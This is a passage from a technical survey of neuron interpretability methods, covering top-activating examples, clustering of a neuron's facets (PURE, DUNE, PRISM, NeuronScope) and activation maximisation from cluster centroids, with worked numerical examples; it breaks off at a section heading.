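The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them. The program saves the result as a "channel", excludes the tokens with the most extreme scores so that it won't find the same channel again, and repeats the search 50 times.

One neuron in Gemma 2 2B has its highest activations, around 2.8, on technical text about negative and positive quantities. It also reaches −4.5 on sentences such as one saying that something "wasn't until 1817". A ranking by highest activation would never show these sentences, although the activation is larger in absolute value. ROTATE found channels for both kinds of text, one with "negative" and "positive" among its top tokens and another with "until".

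ROTATE, which Avrahamy and colleagues call data-free, searches for channels without data but uses data to describe them. The language model that writes the descriptions receives each channel's top examples from a sample of two million tokens, as well as its top vocabulary tokens. When a second model chose which of five channel descriptions explained a strong activation, it was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. ROTATE assumes that a neuron's functions align with the vocabulary, so it is likely to miss a neuron that tracks a token's position in the text or adjusts the model's confidence.

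### The rest of the activation range

Even in a perfect dataset, a neuron's strongest responses may not be typical. In the BERT study, the top lists came disproportionately from odd sentences. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others in activation space filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. The conflicting patterns remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers, so outliers don't explain the whole illusion. But a researcher who reads such lists may learn more about unusual sentences than about the neurons.

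Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on a network comes from its top examples. They set one channel of ResNet50 to zero at a time and recorded the change in the network's output on 50,000 photographs. For each photograph they calculated

I = (ΔAcc − ΔL)/2.

Here ΔAcc is the accuracy that the unit adds on that photograph, as a share of the network's total accuracy. ΔL is the change the unit makes to the loss (a measure of error), as a share of the total loss. They then ranked the photographs by the unit's mean activation and added up the absolute values of I, starting with the top-ranked photograph.

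| Top photographs | Share of all photographs | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

The 15 photographs that MILAN would use account for about 0.25% of the average unit's effect. Each accounts for almost nine times as much as an ordinary photograph, but there are too few of them to make up much of the total.

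The numbers depend partly on using zero as the replacement value. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on one photograph and 1 on 99 others, and its effect is proportional to how far the replacement moves the activation. If the replacement is zero, the top photograph accounts for 5/104 of the effect, or about 5%. If it is the unit's average, 1.04, the top photograph accounts for half. The first calculation includes a constant output that carries no information about the photograph. The test also counts both changes that hurt the network and changes that help it, so small accidental effects accumulate over thousands of images. The test shows that weak activations affect the output, but not that they all mean something.

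Some neurons clearly respond to more than one concept, and their top examples may show only the strongest. One channel near the end of ResNet50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs, but descriptions based on its top examples mention only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit by a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. The predicted activation for a photograph x is w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …, where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present. They fit the weights to the whole range of activations.

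On 10,000 photographs not used in the fitting, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of units near the end of ResNet50, compared with 0.09 for MILAN. A stricter test replaces the real activations with the predicted ones and compares the network's loss on each photograph with its original loss. A score of 1 means the loss is the same, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always using the unit's average activation. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and MILAN 0.01. Describing the whole range of activations is therefore better than describing only the highest ones, but most of what these units do remains unexplained.

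A single weighted sum could hide differences between parts of the range. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe each part separately. They collect a unit's nonzero activations at every location in a set of labelled images and use k-means to sort these numbers into five clusters. The lowest and highest number in each cluster set the limits of a range. For each range, the program looks for a combination of up to three labels, such as "street OR car", that best matches the places where the activation falls within it. The measure of the match is

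IoU = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|,

where M is the set of those places, S is the set of places that fit the labels, and the program adds up both counts over all the images before dividing.

In the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, 93% of 128 units had no specific meaning in their lowest activation range. The best description of that range was typically something like "black OR blue OR grey", which the program also produced for untrained networks. The share of units with no specific meaning fell to 37% in the second range, 1% in the third and none in the top two. Some units became more specific as their activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. Other units responded to different concepts in different ranges, such as one that responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of the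 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, though they call this judgement subjective. An earlier study that looked only at the strongest activations put the figure at 31%.

They also masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. The lowest range thus affects many predictions even though it usually has no describable meaning, which supports the suspicion that an effect on the output is not enough to show that an activation represents something. The strongest activations are unrepresentative but have an unusually large effect for their number. Masking only the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, as many as masking the whole second range.

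Splitting the activation range can't separate different kinds of input that activate a unit equally strongly. The dogs and violins that activate unit 1 in the toy table would fall in the same range, and separating them requires information beyond the unit's own activation. Researchers also have to choose how many ranges to use. La Rosa and colleagues chose five because using more mostly produced the same labels again.

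For language models, the best evidence that top examples give a partial view comes from Avrahamy and colleagues. They used a judge model to choose which of two descriptions better explained an activation of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. One description came from ROTATE and the other from an elaborate process based on top examples. ROTATE's largest advantage was on inputs ranked 100 to 500, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons. Against another method, which combined top examples with vocabulary scores, ROTATE roughly tied on the top 100 inputs and did better on the lower ranks. Even rank 500 is near the top of a large corpus, so the comparison gives little evidence about ordinary activations. In later experiments on predicting a unit's behaviour, people also found weaker responses harder to make sense of.

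### What the examples share and what drives the unit

Top examples usually have something in common. In the BERT study, two annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-example lists for neurons and in 14% of the lists of randomly drawn sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the top-example lists for random directions, which nobody had reason to think the network used.

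Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of activation space. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the sentences farthest out along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic, even if that topic does not become more common along the direction as a whole. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 1.6 patterns per list on average, and two others found fewer than 0.6.

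Things that often appear together in photographs cause the same confusion. Suppose a unit's top nine images all show a bird on a branch. If almost every bird in the dataset sits on a branch, and almost every prominent branch has a bird on it, four quite different units could have the same top nine. The table gives invented activations for each unit.

| Photograph | Bird unit | Branch unit | Unit that needs both | Unit that accepts either |
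|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird on a branch | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bird without the branch | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Branch without the bird | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top examples supply only the first row. To fill in the others, a researcher can look for natural photographs of birds in flight and of bare branches, or make the missing pictures by cropping and editing.

A crop that keeps only the bird tests whether the bird is sufficient to activate the unit, while removing the bird from the full photograph tests whether it is necessary. For the unit that needs both features, the bird is necessary but not sufficient. For the unit that accepts either, it is sufficient but not necessary. That second unit and the bird unit both respond to the crop, so a researcher who tried only the crop could not tell them apart.

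Cropping or editing an image changes more than the feature being tested. Enlarging a crop to fill the frame changes the bird's size, and painting over the branch with grey adds a sharp-edged shape that the unit may respond to. A useful control is to paint over a patch of sky of the same size. If the activation falls as much as it did for the branch, the grey patch may be the cause rather than the missing branch. Pasting the same bird onto a wire, a roof and a lawn avoids grey patches and shows whether the response depends on the setting.

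La Rosa and colleagues raise the similar question of whether a unit recognises planes or only planes in the sky, and they include a test of this kind. They hide everything in an image except the regions that match a unit's description, then use cosine similarity to compare the unit's activations there with those for the full image. For the highest of the five ranges, the average similarity was 0.58 in ResNet18 and 0.27 in AlexNet, an older image network. The described objects alone often failed to reproduce the original pattern of activity, which could be because the surroundings matter, the description is wrong, or a mostly blank image is unlike anything the network saw in training. A high score would not show that the surroundings don't matter, because cosine similarity ignores overall strength and would still be 1 if hiding them halved every activation.

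Text is easier to edit cleanly. Changing "the bird sat on the branch" to "the bird sat on the roof" leaves no grey patch, although it may change how probable the sentence is. The last step of WeightLens is an extreme version of this edit. It removes all the context and keeps a token only if the unit still responds. This shows that the token is sufficient to activate the unit, but it rejects any token that needs its context.

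Avrahamy and colleagues test each channel's description on whole sentences. A language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't, and the channel passes if the neuron's average peak activation is significantly higher on the first set. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The new sentences can break accidental associations in the original corpus, but they can also introduce others. For example, a model that writes 40 sentences about birds is likely to mention trees in many of them. Pairs of sentences that differ in a single word would be a stricter test.

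Another option is to edit the neuron instead of the input. Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each strong example x to the channel v, scaled to length 1, with the largest product x·v. They then removed a channel from the neuron's input weights by replacing w with w − (w·v)v. Removing an example's assigned channel reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero, while removing a different one left it nearly unchanged. Some of this contrast is built into the test, because the edit lowers w·x by (w·v)(x·v) and the assigned channel is the one with the largest x·v. The result shows that the neuron's strong examples depend on separable parts of its weights, but determining whether a part detects birds or branches still requires changing the input.

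## Sorting one neuron's top examples into kinds

If dogs and violins activate a neuron equally strongly, researchers can't tell them apart from its activation alone, so they compare the examples using a more detailed description of each and cluster similar ones.

A facet of a unit is a distinct kind of input that strongly activates it. Multifaceted feature visualization is named after facets and synthesises a separate image for each one. Unit 1 in the toy table has two facets, dogs and violins. A unit that detects peppers might also have two, red peppers and green peppers. The pepper unit's facets are variants of one concept, so "pepper" describes the unit well. Unit 1 is polysemantic because its facets are unrelated, and any single label for it would be incomplete or vague.

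Clustering alone can't tell these cases apart. If we rename the dog rows of the toy table "red pepper" and the violin rows "green pepper", k-means returns the same clusters, because it uses only the numbers. Two clusters are more likely to be variants if they lie much closer to each other than to anything else in the layer. But the researcher still has to decide how close clusters must be to count as variants, and the distances depend on how they chose to describe the examples.

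### Comparing activation vectors

The simplest choice is the layer's own activation vectors, which already separate the dogs from the violins in the toy table. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) used this approach on Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. The probing dataset had 130 photographs from each category of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

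1. Average each channel over all locations, which gives every photograph one activation vector of 2,048 numbers. Take the 100 photographs with the highest values for the chosen neuron.
2. Treat each photograph as its own cluster and keep merging the closest clusters until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. This procedure, agglomerative clustering, determines the number of clusters.
3. Run k-means with that number. Remove outliers and drop any cluster with fewer than five photographs.
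4. Average the remaining vectors in each cluster and scale the result to length 1.

The result is a concept vector, a direction in activation space. For the toy table's dogs it is (0.71, 0.71, 0.04). Along this direction the dogs score about 12 and the other photographs between 6 and 7.4. The dogs stand out, but less clearly than with the weights (1, 1, −1). The average keeps whatever the dogs share with violins and seas, because the calculation never compares the clusters.

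Neuron 35 of Inception V3 responded to apples, sports scenes and, in three photographs, net-like patterns. The method dropped the net-like cluster as too small and removed other outliers, so the two concept vectors describe only 52 of the neuron's top 100 photographs. Neuron 16, which responds to elliptical shapes, produced a single cluster.

Neuron 1 is a real example of the pepper problem. It responds to underwater photographs, which the method split into two clusters, one of general scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. Raising the distance threshold merged the two clusters. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously in activation space, in which case there is no correct number of clusters.

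They also tested their concept vectors on eight people, three of them experts in the field. In four questions, the participants looked for an intruder among photographs that scored highly along one concept vector, and all of their answers were correct. In other questions, they agreed with a proposed label 97% of the time. These results show that the concept vectors have coherent top examples, but they are weak evidence that the network uses those vectors, because even random directions usually had coherent-looking top examples in the BERT study. Giving people the same intruder test on random directions would show how much the clustering contributed.

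### Comparing what drives the unit

An activation vector records everything the layer detects in a photograph, including things unrelated to the chosen neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top photographs also contain aeroplanes or boats, which make their activation vectors differ even though the neuron is responding to the same thing in each.

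PURE compares the photographs by what each unit in the preceding layer contributes to the neuron. The contribution of preceding unit i is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂a/∂Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is that unit's activation and ∂a/∂Aᵢ is how fast the neuron's activation a changes with it. If the neuron simply adds up weighted inputs, the derivative is the weight, so Rᵢ is the weight times the activation. An aeroplane detector may be very active in one of the photographs, but it contributes almost nothing if its weight into the vegetation neuron is close to zero.

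Dreyer and colleagues took the top 100 photographs for neurons in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets and used k-means to split each set in two. They cropped each photograph to the part relevant to the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions in a common space. A good split has small distances within clusters and large ones between them. On this measure, the clusters from their method, PURE, were better than clusters of activation vectors and almost as good as clusters made directly from the crops with DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The same trend held with three, four or five clusters.

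Some of the splits separated unrelated things, such as lipstick and boars, or shaggy dogs and mazes. Another separated white spots on dark round objects from white spots on birds' wings, but these two groups look more like variants of one concept. To find the most polysemantic neurons, Dreyer and colleagues split each neuron's crops into two clusters according to CLIP and subtracted the average distance within clusters from the average distance between them.

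This difference can rank neurons, but a positive value doesn't show that a neuron has two facets. Suppose a neuron's examples lie evenly along a line of length 1, with no groups. With k = 2, k-means cuts the line in the middle. The average distance between two examples is then about 1/6 within a half and 1/2 across the halves, so examples in different clusters are on average three times as far apart as examples in the same cluster.

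Contributions can also mislead in ways that activation vectors may not. If a dog unit receives input from one detector for left-facing dogs and another for right-facing dogs, its contributions will form two clusters for one concept. If dogs and violins activate the same polysemantic unit in the preceding layer, they may produce the same contributions, and clustering will not separate them.

### Dividing the unit into subunits

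PURE sorts a neuron's examples but leaves the neuron unchanged. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neuron with several subunits whose outputs add up to the neuron's original output.

1. **Collect the top k instances.** An instance is one position in one image. In the main experiment, on DINOv2, k was 400,000. The probing dataset had two random positions from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, so this was about the top 16% of each unit's activations, a much wider range than a list of 100 photographs.
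2. **Calculate the contributions.** For each instance, multiply the activation of every preceding unit by its weight into the chosen unit. Scale the resulting vector to length 1, so that only the relative contributions matter.
3. **Cluster the contribution vectors** with an algorithm called HDBSCAN, and represent each cluster by a weighted average of its members, again scaled to length 1.
4. **Divide the weights** among the subunits, one for each cluster.
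5. **Add the subunits' outputs** to recover the original unit.

HDBSCAN searches for dense regions of points. It measures the density around each point by the distance to that point's m-th nearest neighbour. It then sets the distance between any two points to at least the larger of their two neighbour distances, which moves isolated points away from everything else. Next, it links all the points in a tree with the shortest total length and cuts the links from longest to shortest.

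Each cut splits a group in two. If both parts have at least a minimum number of points, they become new clusters. Points in a part below that minimum drop out as noise. The user can keep the clusters that last through the widest range of cuts or, as Bağcı and colleagues usually do, the small ones at the ends of the tree. Each clustered point gets a membership probability, which DUNE uses as the point's weight in the cluster's average.

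To divide the weights, DUNE considers each preceding unit j separately. Write rⱼ(c) for entry j of the vector that represents cluster c, and ρ for a margin between 0 and 1. A set S of clusters wins unit j if

ρ × (the smallest |rⱼ(c)| in S) > the largest |rⱼ(c)| outside S.

The smallest winning set gets the whole weight, divided equally among its members. If no set wins, all the subunits share the weight equally.

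Suppose a unit has weights (2, 1, 1), no constant term and ρ = 0.8. A dog produces the activations (3, 0, 1) in the preceding layer and a violin produces (0, 5, 1). Each example stands for a whole cluster, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Preceding unit 1 | Preceding unit 2 | Preceding unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's contributions | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Violin's contributions | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
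| Dog's contributions, scaled | 0.986 | 0 | 0.164 | |
| Violin's contributions, scaled | 0 | 0.981 | 0.196 | |
| Weights of the dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Weights of the violin subunit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | |

The dog subunit gets the weight from preceding unit 1, and the violin subunit gets the weight from preceding unit 2. For preceding unit 3, the violin cluster has the larger value, but 0.8 × 0.196 = 0.157, which is less than the dog cluster's 0.164, so the subunits share the weight. On the dog, the dog subunit outputs 6.5 and the violin subunit 0.5, which add up to the original 7. On the violin, they output 0.5 and 5.5, which add up to 6.

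With a margin of 0.9, the violin cluster would also get preceding unit 3 (0.9 × 0.196 = 0.177), and the dog would activate the violin subunit at 1 instead of 0.5. DUNE tries 20 margins for each unit and keeps the one that best separates the subunits on their own clusters.

A photograph of a dog beside a violin might produce (3, 5, 1). The original unit outputs 12 and the subunits output 6.5 and 5.5, so the decomposition registers both objects.

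The subunits' outputs add up exactly to the original unit's value only before the activation function. If two subunits output 3 and −2, the original unit's value is 1, and a ReLU leaves it at 1. Applying the ReLU to each subunit first would give 3 + 0 = 3. The network must therefore add the subunits' outputs before it applies the activation function.

Exact recombination is also no evidence that the clusters are right, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original recombines exactly, even a random one. Bağcı and colleagues tested a random division and several others, with about eight subunits per unit. Their coherence score is the average similarity, in the network's own representation, of the 100 images that most activate a subunit. Their prediction score, adapted from Oikarinen and Weng's method, is the correlation between a subunit's activation and a prediction based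 on a single concept.

| Version | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Random division of the weights | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DUNE | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| DUNE with k-means instead of HDBSCAN | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Directions from clustered activation vectors (HDBSCAN) | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Best SAE on coherence | 0.57 | 0.32 |

The random division shows that DUNE's gains don't come just from having more units. It's less clear that the choice between HDBSCAN and k-means matters, since each does better on one score. Clustering activation vectors gives the highest coherence, partly because coherence is measured in the same space as the clustering. It does worse on prediction, which supports using contributions instead. But that version also calculates its outputs differently, by projecting each activation vector onto the centroids, so the gap in prediction may not come only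 from what was clustered.

Another experiment tested whether the subunits have separate effects on a model's behaviour, as the stricter definition of polysemanticity requires. Bağcı and colleagues took photographs whose captions, written by the model LLaVA-OneVision, mentioned a certain object. They identified the subunits that did most to make the model answer "yes" when asked whether the object was there, suppressed them and had the model write a new caption. At one setting, the object disappeared from 54% of captions, while 67% of the other objects remained. At similar removal rates, 60% of the other objects remained with the best SAE and only 41% with the original units. This is better evidence than similar-looking images, but the experiment suppressed subunits of many units at once, so it can't show that any particular unit was divided correctly.

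The results for language models are weaker. In a test on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, a judge saw five passages, four of which activated the same subunit, and had to pick out the other one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 20.8% of the time for DUNE, 20.3% for the original neurons and 27.8% for one of the SAEs. DUNE's score rose to 38.3% when the four passages had to reach at least three quarters of the subunit's maximum activation. The passages that strongly activate a DUNE subunit therefore seem to share a theme, but many that weakly activate it have no clear theme.

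One neuron in this model was split into 24 subunits, eight of which have published descriptions. The subunits for the Middle East and for biological terms are clearly unrelated, but the ones for HTML and CSS code and for font styles in web design could be variants of the same thing.

### Comparing examples with another model

A different model can supply the distances, so that examples count as similar if that model represents them similarly. This adds information that the studied layer may lack, but the clusters may reflect distinctions that don't affect the unit's activation.

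*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) crops a neuron's top 20 photographs to the region of highest activation, turns the crops into feature vectors and clusters them. It then uses CLIP to choose the two concepts from a fixed list that best match each cluster. To check a concept, it generates pictures of it and counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet18, "curly dense coat" passed with 98% of its pictures, while "small round beards" reached only 26%, although both concepts came from the neuron's top examples.

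On ResNet50, the average was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that gives each neuron a label without this check. The new method has an advantage in this comparison because it averages only the concepts that remain after it discards those scoring below the initial average. Without the check, its average was 73%. Removing only the clustering lowered the average from 86% to 82%, so most of the improvement over CLIP-Dissect came from other parts of the method. The method also excludes neurons whose strongest activations are not much higher than their typical ones. The check also depends on how well the generator can draw the concept. The average was 75% for a network trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generated ones.

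*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies a similar idea to text. PRISM samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, spread evenly over that range. A separate language model turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and k-means sorts the vectors into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts in it that activate the neuron most, with the highest-activation tokens marked.

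Each vector represents a whole excerpt of up to 512 tokens, but the neuron may be responding to a single word. The top excerpts for a neuron that detects the word "a" could be about cooking, football and tax law, and k-means would sort them by subject. The marked tokens could help Gemini identify the common word, but only after the clusters have been fixed.

To test a description, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the probability that one of them activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions of a neuron scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single description. But taking the best of five raises the score even when the descriptions were written for other neurons, in which case it was still 0.65. The average over all five of PRISM's descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's.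 PRISM therefore seems to find at least one good description for many neurons, along with several poor ones.

To separate variants of one concept from unrelated concepts, PRISM also calculates the average similarity in meaning between a neuron's five descriptions. A low average counts as a sign of polysemanticity. For one neuron, the descriptions of almost every cluster mentioned units of time, and a person who looked at the same excerpts also labelled most of the clusters "time measurements". But a low average can also mean that the descriptions are bad. In Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of the same neuron were often hardly more alike than descriptions of different neurons. Their average test score was 0.52, so many of them may have been wrong.

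*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) clusters descriptions of a neuron's top texts instead of the texts themselves. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of the texts and breaks them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment". HDBSCAN then clusters the conditions by meaning, with a minimum cluster size of two. GPT-4o takes one condition from each cluster and rewrites it up to five times, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The published scores don't measure the effect of clustering, because the version without rewriting used the same clusters.

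NeuronScope found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the four Llama layers tested, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two other models. These figures are unreliable as counts of unrelated concepts because a neuron's listed meanings can overlap. One Llama neuron has three: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. The second includes the first, and the third includes both, so they may describe the same behaviour at three levels of generality.

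The final descriptions can also leave out meanings found earlier. For another neuron, one of GPT-4o's first explanations was about words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation.

### How many clusters?

The methods choose the number of clusters in different ways, and each depends on a decision by the researcher. PURE and PRISM fix the number in advance. O'Mahony and colleagues set a distance threshold instead. Ji and colleagues use the silhouette score, which for each example is

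s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is an example's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The method tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average score.

For unit 1's top four examples in the toy table, each example is 1.7 from its partner and about 11.4 from the other pair, so two clusters have an average silhouette score of 0.85. Splitting the dogs into two clusters of one lowers the average to 0.42, because a cluster of one scores zero by convention. The score therefore correctly favours two clusters here. But it is undefined for a single cluster, so it can't show that a neuron has only one facet. A researcher needs a separate rule for that, such as a minimum score for accepting any split.

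HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters for each unit and can leave a unit undivided. In one run, DUNE divided 673 of DINOv2's 768 units. The average number of subunits depends on the settings. With the top 60,000 instances per unit, DUNE produced about four subunits per unit in this layer, and with the top 400,000 it produced eight. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 raised the average to 11.4. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the number of directions in the SAEs they were comparing with, so the average of eight subunits per unit is not an estimate of how many concepts a unit has.

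With too few clusters, a cluster can mix facets, and its centroid may represent none of them. If we put all four of unit 1's top examples in one cluster, the centroid is (8.5, 4.5, 4.5), which is equally far from the dogs and the violins.

Rare facets can also be missed, however well the algorithm works. Suppose 5% of a unit's strong examples show a certain facet, and the top examples are like a random draw from them. A list of 20 will miss the facet 36% of the time. A list of 100 will almost always include it, but 44% of the time it will contain fewer than five examples of the facet, so O'Mahony and colleagues' rule would drop it.

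Using too many clusters splits one concept across several of them, as with the neuron for units of time. The extra clusters may also reflect incidental features of the sample, such as background colour. In DUNE, when one concept is split between subunits, each has only part of the original response to it, so suppressing one may have little effect.

The scores don't show how many clusters to use either, because they can be highest at different numbers of clusters. In separate tests on DUNE, reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 100 raised the prediction score from 0.29 to 0.36 but lowered coherence from 0.63 to 0.58.

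Starting with too many clusters is usually safer, because a researcher can merge two that turn out to be variants but can't see a facet hidden inside a larger cluster. Merging them requires judging meaning, which PRISM does by comparing descriptions. There is little evidence that this agrees with human judgement. One of PRISM's developers rated only six examples, without seeing the model's descriptions, and the ratings correlated well with the automatic scores.

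## Starting optimisation from dataset examples and cluster centroids

Sorting a unit's top examples into clusters shows which kinds of photograph activate it, but not which parts of each photograph matter. To look for those parts, researchers can use activation maximisation to synthesise an image for each cluster, with the cluster setting either the starting point or the target of the optimisation.

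### The objective and its penalty

Activation maximisation searches for the input

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)],

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty on inputs that look unnatural. The network's weights stay fixed and only the input changes. According to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced the problem, without a penalty. The usual method is gradient ascent, which calculates how fast the activation and the penalty change with each pixel and takes many small steps of the form

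x ← x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x,

where ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this can get only as far as a local maximum, an input that beats its near neighbours but may not be the best overall.

The penalty is needed because an image has so many pixels. A picture of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours contains 154,587 numbers. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increases the sum raises the activation by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If a photograph of a dog normally gives an activation of 9, this faint noise affects the unit more than the photograph does.

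Real networks behave similarly. Nguyen and colleagues show an image, synthesised without a penalty, that strongly activates a network's "bell pepper" unit but looks like noise to a person. *Feature Visualization* reports that long runs also bring out some of what the unit really detects, but the noise dominates. The noise seems to arise partly because many networks skip or pool positions between layers, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

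A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, although both rows have the same average brightness. *SALVE* (2025), which synthesises images for SAE directions from random noise, combines this penalty with one on large pixel values. Other methods blur the image slightly at each step, or shift and rotate it at random so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Smoothing weakens real edges along with the noise.

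### Why the start matters

Suppose an input is a single number x, and a unit's activation is

a(x) = max(4 − (x + 3)², 6 − (x − 2)²).

This function has a peak of 4 at x = −3 and a higher peak of 6 at x = 2. With no penalty and ε₁ = 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to a peak.

| Steps taken | Start at −2.5 | Start at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −2.60 | 0.00 |
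| 5 | −2.84 | 1.18 |
| 20 | −2.99 | 1.97 |

The start at −2.5 climbs to the lower peak and never reaches the higher one. The start at −0.5 is midway between the peaks but climbs to the one at 2, because the two curves cross at −0.7 and everything to the right of that crossing slopes up towards 2. The set of starts that lead to a peak is that peak's basin of attraction.

Trying many random starts may not reveal both peaks. Nguyen and colleagues report that runs from different random images often end with similar results. One possible reason is that random images all lack shapes, even though they differ at every pixel, so they may all lie in the same basin. In the example, this would be like drawing every start from between −0.6 and −0.4.

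A strong penalty can also prevent the search from finding a facet, wherever it starts. With R(x) = 4x², the example has only one peak, at 0.4, and every start leads there. According to *Feature Visualization*, describing the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels can stretch or shrink the basins, so the same start may lead to a different peak.

### Using a centroid as the target

A target specifies the activation vector that the finished image should produce. Finding an image to match it is called inversion. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, write the quantity to minimise as

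‖Φ(x) − c‖² / ‖c‖² + R(x),

where Φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x and c is the target. If c comes from a photograph, the result is a reconstruction of that photograph from what the layer has kept. If c is a centroid, the result is a synthetic image that stands for the whole cluster.

The centroid of the dogs in the toy table is (8.5, 8.5, 0.5). Dog 1 matches it with an error of 0.5%, so an image close to the target exists. The centroid of all four of unit 1's top examples, (8.5, 4.5, 4.5), is a worse target. Dog 1 has an error of 29% against it, and no natural image may come close. Inversion also stops raising unit 1 once its activation reaches 8.5, whereas activation maximisation would keep raising it.

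*Feature Visualization* describes Wei and colleagues as clustering activations over the training set and optimising for the centroids, but they describe a looser method themselves. They cluster the vectors that a class's training photographs produce in fc7, a layer near the end of an image classifier, and call the clusters topics. They then maximise the class's unit in fc8, a layer with one unit for each class of object. During this optimisation, they fix which fc7 units the ReLU lets through to match a topic, so only units that are active in the topic can contribute. This "mask" leaves the strengths of those units free, so it constrains the image less than a centroid would.

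Wei and colleagues also give a partial justification for averaging in fc7. Each class score is a weighted sum of the fc7 activations. If the "orange" score is 3 higher than the "lemon" score for one photograph and 5 higher for another, it is 4 higher for the average of their fc7 vectors. So if the network classifies a set of fc7 vectors as oranges, it also classifies their centroid as an orange. This may not hold for the average of the photographs' pixels. In the two-peak example, the inputs −3 and 2 have activations of 4 and 6, which average 5, but the average input, −0.5, has an activation of −0.25.

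The images for different topics varied in scale, angle, colour and content. In a related experiment, Wei and colleagues used random masks to switch off half of the fc6 and fc7 units, and synthesised images from two random starts for each mask. Changing the mask altered the object's style more than changing the start did.

The starting image still matters when the optimisation has a target activation vector, because different images can have almost the same vector. Wei and colleagues inverted a photograph's activations in the last convolutional layer, starting from copies of the photograph with the red, green and blue channels shuffled. The finished images had very different colours, although their activation vectors were within 1% of the target.

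To correct the colours, they added a penalty based on real photographs. For each patch of the image, the program finds the closest match in a database of natural patches. It then moves the image towards those matches and repeats the process. They tested this on 100 photographs by measuring how far the reconstruction was from the original, relative to the size of the original's pixel values. An earlier inversion method had an error of 0.51 when it started from white noise and 0.45 when it started from matching patches. Using the patches in the penalty as well reduced the error to 0.32, so the better start accounted for about a third of the total improvement.

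### Using a cluster's mean image as the start

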